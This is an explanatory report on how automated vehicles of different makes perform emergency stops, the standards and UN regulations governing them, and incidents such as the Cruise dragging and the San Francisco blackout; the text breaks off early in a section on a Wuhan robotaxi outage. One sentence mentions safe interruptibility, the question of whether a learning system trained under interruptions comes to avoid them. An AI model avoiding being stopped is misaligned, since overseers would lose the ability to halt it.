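# Emergency-stop signals shared between automated vehicles of different manufacturers

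## What does it mean for an automated vehicle to make an emergency stop?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose hardware and software can drive it unsupervised for at least part of a trip. There may be no driver on board when it has to make an emergency stop, so the manufacturer has to decide beforehand whether it brakes where it is or heads for the hard shoulder, how hard it brakes, and how it warns the traffic behind. Each manufacturer makes these choices in its own software, but the vehicles share the same roads. This raises the question of whether vehicles of different makes could act on a common signal to stop, and how much their manufacturers would have to tell one another for it to work.

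Governments have only begun to agree on common rules. The first global technical regulation on automated driving received formal approval in June 2026, according to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026). The US Department of Transportation expects human drivers to share the road with automated vehicles through a long transition, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles*, which summarises the department's September 2026 strategy.

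### The system and its limits

Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016, a document of the engineers' association SAE International. The 2021 edition was also published jointly with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* carries that text. J3016 defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that can together perform the whole "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. That task includes everything a driver does from moment to moment (steering, accelerating, braking, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling), but not choosing the destination. Automatic emergency braking is not sustained. It acts only for a moment when a collision threatens and leaves the driver's role unchanged, so SAE does not count it as driving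 automation.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) defines levels from 0 to 5, of which only Levels 3 to 5 involve an ADS. Below Level 3, a human drives or supervises throughout. A Level 3 system drives under defined conditions but needs a human to take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. A Level 4 system also drives only under defined conditions, but it needs no human to keep the risk down when something goes wrong. A Level 5 system would drive wherever a human can. No system had reached Level 5 by the start of 2026, according to Kommersant's explainer *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, which gives Waymo's driverless taxi service as an example of Level 4. SAE adds that the taxonomy, known as J3016, is not a safety standard. The levels describe how tasks are divided between the human and the system, so being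 Level 4 doesn't in itself make a car safe.

The "defined conditions", called the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances for which the makers designed the system. This domain can be very small. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) recounts that until recently the Level 3 systems of the German premium brands worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. Heavy rain or the end of the approved stretch put such a car outside its domain. BMW is dropping its system from the 7 Series this year, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same in two of its models. If that holds, the question of how a car stops without human help will mostly concern Level 4 for some time.

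### From a fault to a standstill

The fallback is the response of a human or the automated driving system (ADS) when the ADS can no longer drive as intended. This can happen when a radar fails or when the car reaches the edge of its operational design domain, the conditions in which the ADS is designed to operate.

At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat is the first fallback. The ADS issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds, perhaps more slowly, while that person takes over. If the car is still fit to drive, the person may continue without stopping. Some Level 3 systems can pull over by themselves when there is a clear shoulder, but this is not guaranteed. An interview in SAE's magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) gave the example of a failure on a bridge without shoulders. At Levels 4 and 5, the ADS must be able to carry out the fallback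 itself, even where there is no shoulder.

The fallback is meant to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which the J3016 text at iTeh Standards describes as "a stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle reaches this condition through a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), which ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) treats as the ADS's own automated fallback. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 4 vehicle in a city centre suffers a serious failure, switches on its hazard flashers, moves to the side of the road, parks, and then summons assistance.

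Depending on the failure and the road, a minimal risk condition may also be a stop in the vehicle's current path, or a drive back to the depot. A writer at the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) called the term ambiguous. It can describe both a car in its garage and a car standing in the middle lane of a motorway. "Minimal" means the least risk that the vehicle can reach in its circumstances, which may still be a lot. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue that a vehicle that brakes without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it stops, because braking this way involves no comparison of risks. They add that even a proper minimal risk manoeuvre can leave more risk than is acceptable.

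If the Level 3 user never responds, or a catastrophic event disables the ADS, a simpler function of the vehicle may bring it to a controlled stop in its path. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy and does not count it as fallback by the ADS. Engineers have good reason to separate the two, but they can look the same to the driver of a nearby car, who sees a vehicle slow down in its lane and stay there.

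### Three events with one name

"Emergency stop" in everyday use covers at least three different things that an automated vehicle might do.

The most familiar kind of emergency stop is hard braking to avoid a collision, as when a child runs into the road and the car brakes as hard as it can. The system is working normally, and at Levels 3 to 5 SAE treats crash avoidance as part of the automated driving system's job. The cause is in front of the vehicle, the event lasts a few seconds, and the car continues its trip once the road is clear.

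A vehicle starts an MRM because of an internal problem or a limit of its design, so the road ahead may be empty. It often has time to choose where to stop and to brake gently. The trip usually ends there, at least until somebody has looked at the car. Manufacturers decide when a fault should trigger an MRM. ISO left that decision out of its standard on the grounds that the industry has not agreed on how to classify the cases.

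A stop ordered from outside differs from both, because the vehicle may be working properly and well inside its operational design domain. The order might come from a police officer, a taxi fleet's control room, roadside equipment or another vehicle. SAE's definitions cover this case only loosely. They give two occasions for a fallback, a failure and an exit from the domain, and an outside order is neither. The phrase about a trip that "should not" go on could be read to include such an order, but it doesn't specify who decides that the trip should end.

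The closest current practice is remote driving, in which a person at a distant desk steers and brakes the vehicle over a radio link. Brettin and colleagues describe a case that shows how much the vehicle depends on that link. An automated car reaches a construction site that its ADS cannot handle and calls a remote operator, who starts driving it through. Halfway along, the connection fails. The operator can no longer control the car, and the ADS is outside the conditions it was designed for, so neither can be relied on to bring the car to a sensible stop. It might run into the workers, or brake at full force and be hit from behind. An ordered stop therefore needs a system on board that can carry it out well, which the person giving the order cannot supply from a distance.

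If the driving software learns from experience, an ordered stop is also an interruption, meaning an outside intervention that replaces the action the software would have chosen with another, such as braking. A separate theory, called safe interruptibility, deals with whether a system trained under interruptions learns to avoid them.

### Why a car has no red button

The phrase "emergency stop" suggests the red button on a factory machine. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the standard for that button, requires that a single human action start the stop, that the stop override all other functions of the machine, and that it last until someone deliberately resets it. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* summarises the two permitted types of stop. In category 0, the power to the moving parts goes off at once. In category 1, the machine first slows under control with the power on, and loses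 power only when it has come to rest.

For a car at 100 km/h, an emergency stop can only be analogous to category 1, the controlled stop. Category 0 makes no sense at that speed. If only the motor lost power, air and rolling resistance might slow the car by some 0.3 m/s², and it would take about 1.3 kilometres and a minute and a half to stop. If the steering and brakes lost power as well, the car would cover that distance with nothing to keep it in its lane. Stopping all motion at once is no better, since a car whose wheels lock cannot steer. Firm braking at 4 m/s² takes just under 100 metres and about seven seconds, during which the car must still steer and sense what is around it.

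One ISO requirement for emergency stops does not carry over well to the road. The function should be designed so that nobody has to think about the consequences before pressing the button. This is reasonable in a factory, where the designer knows the machine and its surroundings, can work out in advance what happens when it halts, and fixes which section of machinery each button controls. On a motorway, the consequences depend on who is driving behind, how close they are, the road surface, and whether there is a shoulder, and all of that changes from one second to the next. The vehicle therefore has to assess the effects at the moment of stopping if the person who orders the stop does not.

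Some of the factory standard would also make sense for road vehicles. An emergency stop would hold until a person lifts it, and resetting it would not by itself set the vehicle moving again.

### Telling others and ordering others

For example, three cars might be driving themselves at 100 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway when the forward radar fails on the first, a car of make A. Its ADS begins an MRM, finds no gap between the lorries to reach the shoulder, and brakes in its lane. The two cars behind it, first one of make B and then one of make C, have no faults.

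Car A might give a stop notice, which is a signal that it is braking hard, stopping or stopped. Brake lamps and hazard flashers are stop notices, and a radio message can be one. Cars B and C then each choose their own response. B may change lanes. C, further back, may only need to slow down a little, and a car two lanes over can ignore the notice.

A stop command is a signal for the receiving vehicle to stop. If B and C receive one and obey it, three cars will be stationary on the motorway instead of one. That is the right result if a bridge has collapsed ahead, but a bad one if the only problem is a fault in A's radar.

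A false notice should cause little more than needless slowing if the receiver checks it against its own sensors, but a false command stops healthy vehicles in moving traffic. Anyone who designs a command must therefore specify who may send it and how a receiver can tell that it is genuine. This difference also means that a good record for notices is weak evidence that commands would work.

### What the makers keep to themselves

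The cars in this scene come from companies that do not share data, so B does not receive A's camera images or other sensor readings. B also lacks A's detailed map, which may show where the shoulder narrows, and the path A has planned for the next few seconds. A's maker does not share its software or the logs used to train it. B therefore cannot directly determine whether A is planning to stop in the lane or is still searching for a way to the side.

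There are commercial reasons to expect this to last. The interview study *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) asked why companies that develop automated vehicles so rarely release their records of crashes and near-crashes. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as private and a source of competitive advantage. The records are expensive to assemble and contain much of what a company has learned, and sharing them was politically fraught even between teams at the same firm. The same reluctance seems likely to extend to planned paths, since these also reveal something about how the software drives. However, the study's findings concern records made after the event, and a company that guards those might still be willing to broadcast where its car will be in three seconds.

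The only information that remains public is what any road user can get from lamps or, where both vehicles carry the equipment, from radio messages in a standardised format. Regulators can add to this information without asking for anyone's data. In October 2026 the US road safety agency NHTSA proposed standard requirements for the colour, placement and brightness of cyan marker lamps on vehicles with an ADS, according to The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). Manufacturers would not have to fit the lamps, but any they fitted would have to comply. The driver behind could tell from such a lamp what kind of car is ahead, but not what it will do next.

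## What do standards and regulations require of a vehicle that stops itself?

If a common rule fixed how every automated vehicle must stop, car B could predict what car A will do without access to A's data. Existing rules specify fairly clearly when a vehicle must stop itself, but they are vaguer about how hard it may brake and largely leave the stopping place to the manufacturer. None requires a vehicle to stop because another vehicle signals it to.

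### ISO's straight stop and in-lane stop

ISO 23793-1:2024 deals only with the minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). Like other ISO standards, it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. The contents list of its April 2024 final draft divides MRMs into traffic lane stops and road shoulder stops. Only the two simplest types have control requirements and test procedures. In a straight stop (type 1), the vehicle brakes without steering to follow the lane. In an in-lane stop (type 2), it steers to stay in its lane.

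Each type has its own clauses on operating speed, what the vehicle must be able to detect, acceleration, lateral control and where the vehicle comes to rest. Speed and steering matter because a car that brakes in a straight line on a bend can leave its lane. On a motorway bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car braking from 100 km/h at 4 m/s² without steering would drift about 4.6 metres, more than the width of a lane, and end up in the neighbouring lane or on the shoulder. From 60 km/h it would drift only about 60 centimetres and would probably still be inside its lane. At motorway speeds, a straight stop therefore makes sense mainly for a car that can no longer detect or follow its lane.

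The standard sets out basic principles for deciding which type of stop a vehicle can perform in a given situation, and it has a clause on changing from one type to another. Car A might need to change if it set off for the shoulder, found no gap between the lorries and had to stop in its own lane instead. The principles leave room for judgement, so two manufacturers could apply them to the same fault in the same traffic and choose different stops.

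Other clauses require the vehicle to monitor its own condition and that of the ADS, and to manage the standstill once it has stopped. They also set requirements for human takeover during the manoeuvre, for resuming the trip afterwards, and for status information inside and outside the vehicle. The tests cover the basic manoeuvre and the human takeover.

The standard covers only light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5, so an automated bus or lorry falls outside it. It also excludes the design work that keeps the manoeuvre dependable despite component failures or errors in sensing the scene, which ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 cover. It classifies the shoulder stop but sets no control requirements for it. The title calls the document "Part 1", so ISO presumably plans to cover the harder types in later parts.

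The ISO standard's largest omission is that it does not specify how a vehicle detects a failure or when it should start a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). Two cars with the same radar fault could therefore both conform even if one stopped at once and the other drove on to the next exit.

Because the standard does not specify what may start an MRM, a manufacturer could let a shared stop signal, sent by radio, start one. The requirements for an in-lane stop would still govern what the car did next, and the signal could refer to a type of MRM that ISO has already described. However, the standard does not require manufacturers to accept such a signal.

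### Ten seconds for the driver

Binding rules for vehicles in much of the world come from WP.29, a forum of governments under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Under its older treaty, an authority examines and approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and other countries that apply the same regulation recognise the approval. UN Regulation No. 157 applies this procedure to automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function. UNECE calls the regulation the "first regulatory step" for automated driving systems. It at first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, but amendments in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted lane changes.

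No. 157 is much more specific than the ISO standard about how a stop begins. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand, and it must escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the system starts an MRM, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. If the system or the vehicle has a severe failure, the MRM may start at once. The hazard lights come on when the MRM starts, and it continues until the vehicle is at a standstill unless the driver takes control.

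During the MRM the system must aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². The car may brake harder after a severe failure, or for a very short time, for instance to rouse the driver with a jolt. The target also doesn't apply to braking for an imminent collision, which No. 157 treats as a separate emergency manoeuvre in which the car may use its full braking power.

If a car travelling at 130 km/h holds its speed for the ten seconds of warning, it covers about 360 metres, and braking at 4 m/s² takes roughly another 160 metres. A car behind it has plenty of time to react if its driver or software notices what is happening. The warning inside the first car does not alert other traffic, because the hazard lights come on only at the end of the ten seconds.

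The car normally stops in its own lane, although the amended regulation allows a system with the necessary equipment to change lanes during the manoeuvre if this lowers the risk. If a driver falls asleep on a motorway, the car still usually ends up stationary in a traffic lane with its hazard lights on.

### What the UN forum adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026 WP.29 adopted two texts that cover much more than lane keeping. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 Agreement, the treaty on type approval and mutual recognition. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under the 1998 Agreement, which also includes countries that do not use type approval, such as the United States. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States support the new rules.

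No. 185 is not yet law anywhere. In a treaty notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 Agreement six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will be adopted and would enter into force the same day, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The UN News report that the rules would take effect in "roughly one month" therefore cannot be right for No. 185. The regulation will not bind a country that has objected to it or has given notice that it will not apply it from the date it enters into force.

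GTR No. 26 takes effect less directly, through national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 Agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of a GTR. A country that concludes it cannot do so gives WP.29 its reason in writing. A manufacturer in the United States therefore has no new duty until the US government creates one. National versions may also differ. China's representative told a UNECE working party in January 2026 that her country's regulation builds on the draft GTR but has additional and more detailed provisions.

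The two UN proposals cover a wider range of vehicles than ISO 23793-1. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the proposal for No. 185, lists cars, buses, goods vehicles of all sizes and two classes of light four-wheeled vehicles. UNECE's *ADS: Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) applies to passenger and goods vehicles. An automated bus would need approval under No. 185 in countries that apply it, but ISO 23793-1 has no requirements for how a bus should carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM).

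Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market, and contrasts this with setting a single performance figure. The general benchmark is a competent and careful human driver.

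The approach suits a technology that varies so much between manufacturers, since one braking figure is unlikely to suit both a small delivery robot and a coach with standing passengers. Its weakness is that it depends heavily on who checks the argument. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly intervenes after the vehicles are on the road. It wanted independent assessment before deployment. A safety case also gives the makers of other cars, including car B, no number they can rely on, even if it persuades an authority that car A stops safely.

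### From "minimal" to "mitigated"

The SAE vocabulary J3016 and UN Regulation No. 157 both call the risk that remains after a stop "minimal". UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 use "mitigated risk condition", though some of the old wording remained until late in the drafting. UNECE's *ADS: Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)* replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in two rows of an annex table. In May 2026, UNECE's *ADS: Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137 (UNR)* made the same change in the text of No. 185.

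The new word, "mitigated", seems weaker. It suggests only that stopping has made things less dangerous than driving on, whereas a manufacturer would find it hard to prove after the event that its vehicle had reached the lowest possible risk. The condition may also be easier to satisfy, because a car with a failed radar has arguably mitigated a risk as soon as it stops, wherever that is.

A British paper of September 2026 raises open questions about how to define the condition, how to assess its risk and what obligations follow it, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that catalogues and summarises the UN working papers.

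Proposed guidance is more concrete about the stopped vehicle's condition. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a vehicle that has come to a complete stop and applied its parking brake, possibly with its hazard lights on. This description fits a car on the hard shoulder as well as one in a live lane.

The new rules also include the figure of 4 m/s², but it has a smaller role than in No. 157. It is a deceleration threshold in the same annex table where the drafters changed the wording. In May they removed the square brackets around it, which in UN drafts mark text still under negotiation. The annex appears to be a catalogue of driving situations, since another of its tables lists the behaviour of pedestrians, cyclists and animals. The threshold is therefore weak evidence that every vehicle under No. 185 will brake at 4 m/s² or less when it stops itself.

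### When the vehicle must fall back, and where it may stop

The new rules distinguish two kinds of automated driving feature. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer from a vehicle-security company, an ADSF-1 needs a "fallback user" who can resume control on request, while an ADSF-2 is designed to work without one. They correspond roughly to Level 3 and Level 4. If an ADSF-1's fallback user is unavailable or fails to respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition.

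A vehicle may stop itself for reasons other than a missing driver. The British paper lists collisions, faults, departures from the operational design domain, failed handovers to the fallback user and "remote termination", in which someone at a distance disables the automated feature. J3016 lists only two occasions for fallback.

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have already submitted amendments to tighten the rules on handing control to the user, for a working-group meeting in Sydney in October 2026. One would require an ADSF-1 to fall back to a mitigated risk condition whenever there is too little time to hand over safely. Another would require the fallback if the user is still not suitably engaged when the available time runs out. A third would make the vehicle escalate its warnings if the user is slow to react. According to GlobalAutoRegs's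 summary, these proposals depend on the time available in the situation, whereas No. 157 sets a minimum of ten seconds.

The rules are far less specific about how the vehicle reaches its stopping place. According to the proposed guidance, the driving requirements establish when a mitigated risk condition is necessary, but not the process for reaching it or the state in which that process ends. In the guidance, the process is expected to vary with the situation and the vehicle's capabilities. A vehicle might stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the motorway, or drive to the nearest parking spot.

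Canada has proposed to go a little further. It would replace the phrase "end states" with "possible vehicle resting positions" and give a lane, a shoulder and a parking spot as examples. It would also require the ADS to select a mitigated risk condition as well as try to reach it, so the vehicle would have to compare its options.

The drafters have also put off deciding whether vehicles with and without a fallback user should stop differently. UNECE's *ADS: Proposal to remove explanation for para. 7.3.1.14* (2026) recommended deleting a passage on this from the guidance because the group had not fully explored the differences and preferred not to speculate. The difference matters because the person in the driver's seat of an ADSF-1 may wake up and move the car off the carriageway, whereas an empty taxi stays where it is until help arrives.

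However, Consumer Reports notes that the draft GTR also requires an ADS to avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic flow. A manufacturer whose cars regularly stopped in busy lanes when they could have reached a shoulder might find that hard to defend in a safety case. But the authority interpreting the requirement would have a good deal of discretion over what counts as "unreasonable".

The guidance will not close these gaps by itself, because UNECE's *ADS: Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026) provides explanations and examples without adding obligations. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), WP.29 may adopt the guidance in March 2027, so No. 185 could be in force for several weeks without an official explanation.

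### Reporting a stop that goes wrong

Manufacturers have to report how their vehicles perform once they are on the road. Consumer Reports describes three tiers of reporting in the draft GTR: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on broader trends. Reportable occurrences include an ADS failing to achieve a mitigated risk condition when it needs to.

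In *ADS: Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (April 2026), SAE International argued that the regulation does not require a report when a vehicle achieves the minimal risk condition in an unsafe location, or when it gets into conflicts with other traffic on the way to that condition. SAE's reason was that the regulation never defines an unsafe stop location. On this reading, if car A stops in the middle lane and applies its parking brake, it has achieved the condition, and its manufacturer has no failed stop to report.

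The final text does not seem to have changed this. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists the changes between April and June, including amendments to the fallback requirements and the data-recording specifications, but does not mention reporting where a vehicle stops.

In July the working group returned to the matter in the guidance and moved further toward SAE's position. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group removed the provisions on the chosen stop location and added that a stop counts as failed if the ADS does not reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer defined in its own safety case. The group agreed to work further on cases in which the stop location may have contributed to a collision before the vehicle moved away.

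SAE's objection to the wording is reasonable, because manufacturers cannot reliably report "unsafe" locations without a definition of "unsafe", and a spot that is harmless at four in the morning may be dangerous at rush hour. A reporting duty could instead require manufacturers to record where each vehicle stopped, using categories such as the lane, shoulder and parking spot in Canada's proposal, and leave the authorities to judge whether the location was safe. Without these records, a fleet that routinely blocks traffic could have an excellent record with a regulator that counts only failed stops.

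Other reporting duties may apply to some of these cases. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on unreasonable risks covers limitations that affect how well an ADS can drive within its declared domain. Repeatedly stopping just beyond a blind bend might qualify, again depending on what the manufacturer and the authority consider unreasonable. In the United States, Consumer Reports wants incident reports to show whether the vehicle had started to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which would at least connect such stops with the crashes that follow them.

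### Does the EU's stop button apply to cars?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to let human overseers interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. At first, this looks like a general duty to provide an emergency stop.

This duty does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles. The Act groups them with aircraft, ships' equipment and other products that already have their own EU safety legislation. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to this group, and Article 14 is not one of them. Instead, the Act amends the vehicle legislation to require the European Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components in vehicles. A future vehicle regulation could therefore extend a stop-button duty to cars, in a form the Commission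 chooses.

Such a rule could go in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which lays down the procedures and technical specifications for approving the ADS of fully automated vehicles. The regulation has so far covered few vehicles. Since 2022, the European Union has admitted driverless vehicles for specific uses under a small-series scheme, which allows at most 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year. According to a 2026 EU act, large-scale deployment has since become possible, and the technology is ready for uses such as automated valet parking.

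Even if Article 14 applied in full, it would not lead to a shared stop signal. It concerns people who oversee a particular system, such as the staff in a taxi company's control room, and gives no role to a car in front with a different owner and manufacturer.

### Stopping on an order from outside

The table compares the texts on the points that matter most to a vehicle nearby.

| Text | Whom it binds | What starts the stop | How hard the vehicle may brake | Where it may stop | Must it obey an outside stop signal? |
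|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 23793-1:2024 | Nobody, unless a law or contract adopts it | Left open | Subject to a clause on deceleration control | On a straight path (type 1) or in its lane (type 2); no control requirements yet for the shoulder | No |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Manufacturers seeking approval for automated lane keeping | No response from the driver for at least 10 seconds, or a severe failure | Aim of at most 4 m/s², with exceptions | Usually in its lane; some systems may change lanes first | No |
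| UN Regulation No. 185 | Once in force, manufacturers seeking approval in countries that apply it | Among other causes, a fault, an exit from the domain or a failed handover | A 4 m/s² threshold in one annex table; otherwise a matter for the safety case | Lane, shoulder, off the motorway or a parking spot, according to proposed guidance | No general duty |
| GTR No. 26 | Governments, which decide what to take into national law | As for No. 185 | As for No. 185 | As for No. 185 | No general duty |
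| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk AI systems, but not directly those of type-approved vehicles | A human overseer | No figure | Anywhere that counts as a "safe state" | Only from its own overseers |

"No general duty" needs some qualification for No. 185 and GTR No. 26, which require an ADS to obey traffic rules and react appropriately to priority vehicles such as ambulances. An outside signal can therefore affect what the ADS does. But the vehicle perceives and interprets such signals for itself, much as a human driver would, which is different from having to carry out a radio message with a fixed meaning.

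Remote termination comes closest to a stop command. In a paper for the Sydney meeting, the United Kingdom described it as disabling an automated driving feature until someone rescinds the order. The factory emergency stop also holds until a person resets it. The British paper on the mitigated risk condition lists remote termination as a reason for a vehicle to enter that condition, so the UN discussions already include a stop that is decided outside the vehicle and may be unrelated to a fault.

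That does not make it a common signal. The United Kingdom discusses remote termination as a form of remote support, alongside remote fleet management, remote assistance and remote driving. It proposes first to agree on categories and definitions, in a supplement that would create no new requirements. Possible requirements would come later, including how an ADS should behave when the remote support it expects does not arrive.

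The second phase of the UN work, which begins with a meeting in The Hague in December 2026, could add requirements. Its topics include the mitigated risk condition, connectivity, remote assistance, and priority vehicles together with "road safety agents". A duty to respond to a shared stop signal could fit under several of these, but the list does not commit the group to proposing one. The group has until January 2029 to deliver draft proposals. In the United States, NHTSA is updating voluntary guidance on topics that may include emergency responders and remote assistance, and it will accept comments until at least July 2027.

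## When does stopping create a new danger?

A stationary vehicle is an obstacle, and several of them can close a road. Whether a stop makes anyone safer depends on what is around the vehicle and on how many others stop at the same time. Yet regulators and standards bodies mostly treat the problem as solved once the vehicle has stopped, and the new UN rules may not oblige a manufacturer to report that its vehicle stopped in a dangerous place.

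### Stopped, but not safe

Even a proper minimal risk manoeuvre can leave too much risk, as Brettin and colleagues point out. They distinguish a minimal risk condition from a "safe state", a term they take from earlier research on vehicle faults. A vehicle is in a safe state if its risk is below the threshold at which it becomes unreasonable, but a minimal risk condition may exceed that threshold. For example, a car whose radar fails in a tunnel without a shoulder can stop in its lane or drive on with impaired sensing, and even the less risky option may be unacceptable.

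Some of the same researchers had earlier simulated the simplest fallback, in which a remotely driven car loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line while another vehicle follows it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following vehicle reacted, and concluded that, under their assumptions, this fallback could be considered unsafe.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, one behind the other, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². If the car in front also brakes at 8 m/s², the driver behind needs a gap of about 21 metres to avoid hitting it. If the car in front brakes at 4 m/s², about 9 metres is enough. But gentle braking mostly helps traffic that is already close behind. A driver who arrives later meets a stationary car and, at 80 km/h with the same reaction time and braking, needs about 64 metres to stop.

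Brettin and colleagues propose that a remotely driven vehicle should drive only where an onboard system could bring it to an adequate minimal risk condition if the connection failed. The operator would then have to prove that the vehicle can stop acceptably anywhere on its route, rather than that the radio link is reliable enough, which they consider almost impossible to prove. This requirement might rule out some bridges and tunnels. However, it covers only a single vehicle's capability, and a stop that is acceptable while other traffic keeps moving might not be acceptable if the neighbouring cars stopped too.

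### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 6 metres, reaching roughly 11 km/h, before it stopped again. She was seriously injured.

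California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise told the US regulator NHTSA that the software could make a car pull over after a collision when the car should have stayed where it was.

The Cruise car had already stopped, then moved again to get out of the traffic lane, which is usually safer. A rule that cars must stay put after any collision would have prevented the second injury, but it would also leave cars in traffic lanes after trivial bumps.

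The case also shows a limit to the view that a vehicle must assess its surroundings before it can minimise risk, because the Cruise car assessed its surroundings incorrectly. A vehicle's assessment may be least reliable just after a crash or a sensor failure, when it has to choose where to stop.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its driverless cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote employee and waits for an answer before crossing. According to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After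 SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*, the company counted more than 7,000 successful crossings of dark signals that day.

At about 5 pm, the requests began to far exceed their usual volume. Employees took longer to answer, leaving some cars waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. According to a company statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, it directed the fleet to pull over and park so it could return the cars to their depots in waves.

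The cars made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, which is a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these cases the car later drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the others. This agrees with a summary of a March 2026 city hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, which reports at least 63 manual retrievals. The summary also describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops, not cars, since only 829 cars were in the area.

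Even the number of stops is an imperfect measure of the disruption. Waymo points out that the count may include cars held up by ordinary congestion or by another stopped vehicle, and that some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, reports that a disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance on its way to a call and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew that was joining colleagues at a working fire. In seven reported incidents, immobilised Waymos blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was 41 minutes late. The agency attributes no injury or death to the stopped cars.

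A fire crew also had to move a Waymo at the burning substation. The first unit arrived there at 2:20 pm, more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog cannot explain every obstruction.

The stopped cars also took up the time of people dealing with the blackout. Emergency dispatchers, who received about 40% more calls than on an average day, made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. Those calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, and dispatchers spent most of that time on hold. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes.

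Waymo and SFMTA differ on how serious the problem of stalled cars was. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes many more went unrecorded because staff had more urgent things to do, but concedes that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

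### The Wuhan outage

Police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026 that driverless taxis had stopped in the road and could not move, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*. The taxis belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites a traffic officer who said in a video that at least 100 vehicles were affected. Later reports give counts from 80 to about 200.

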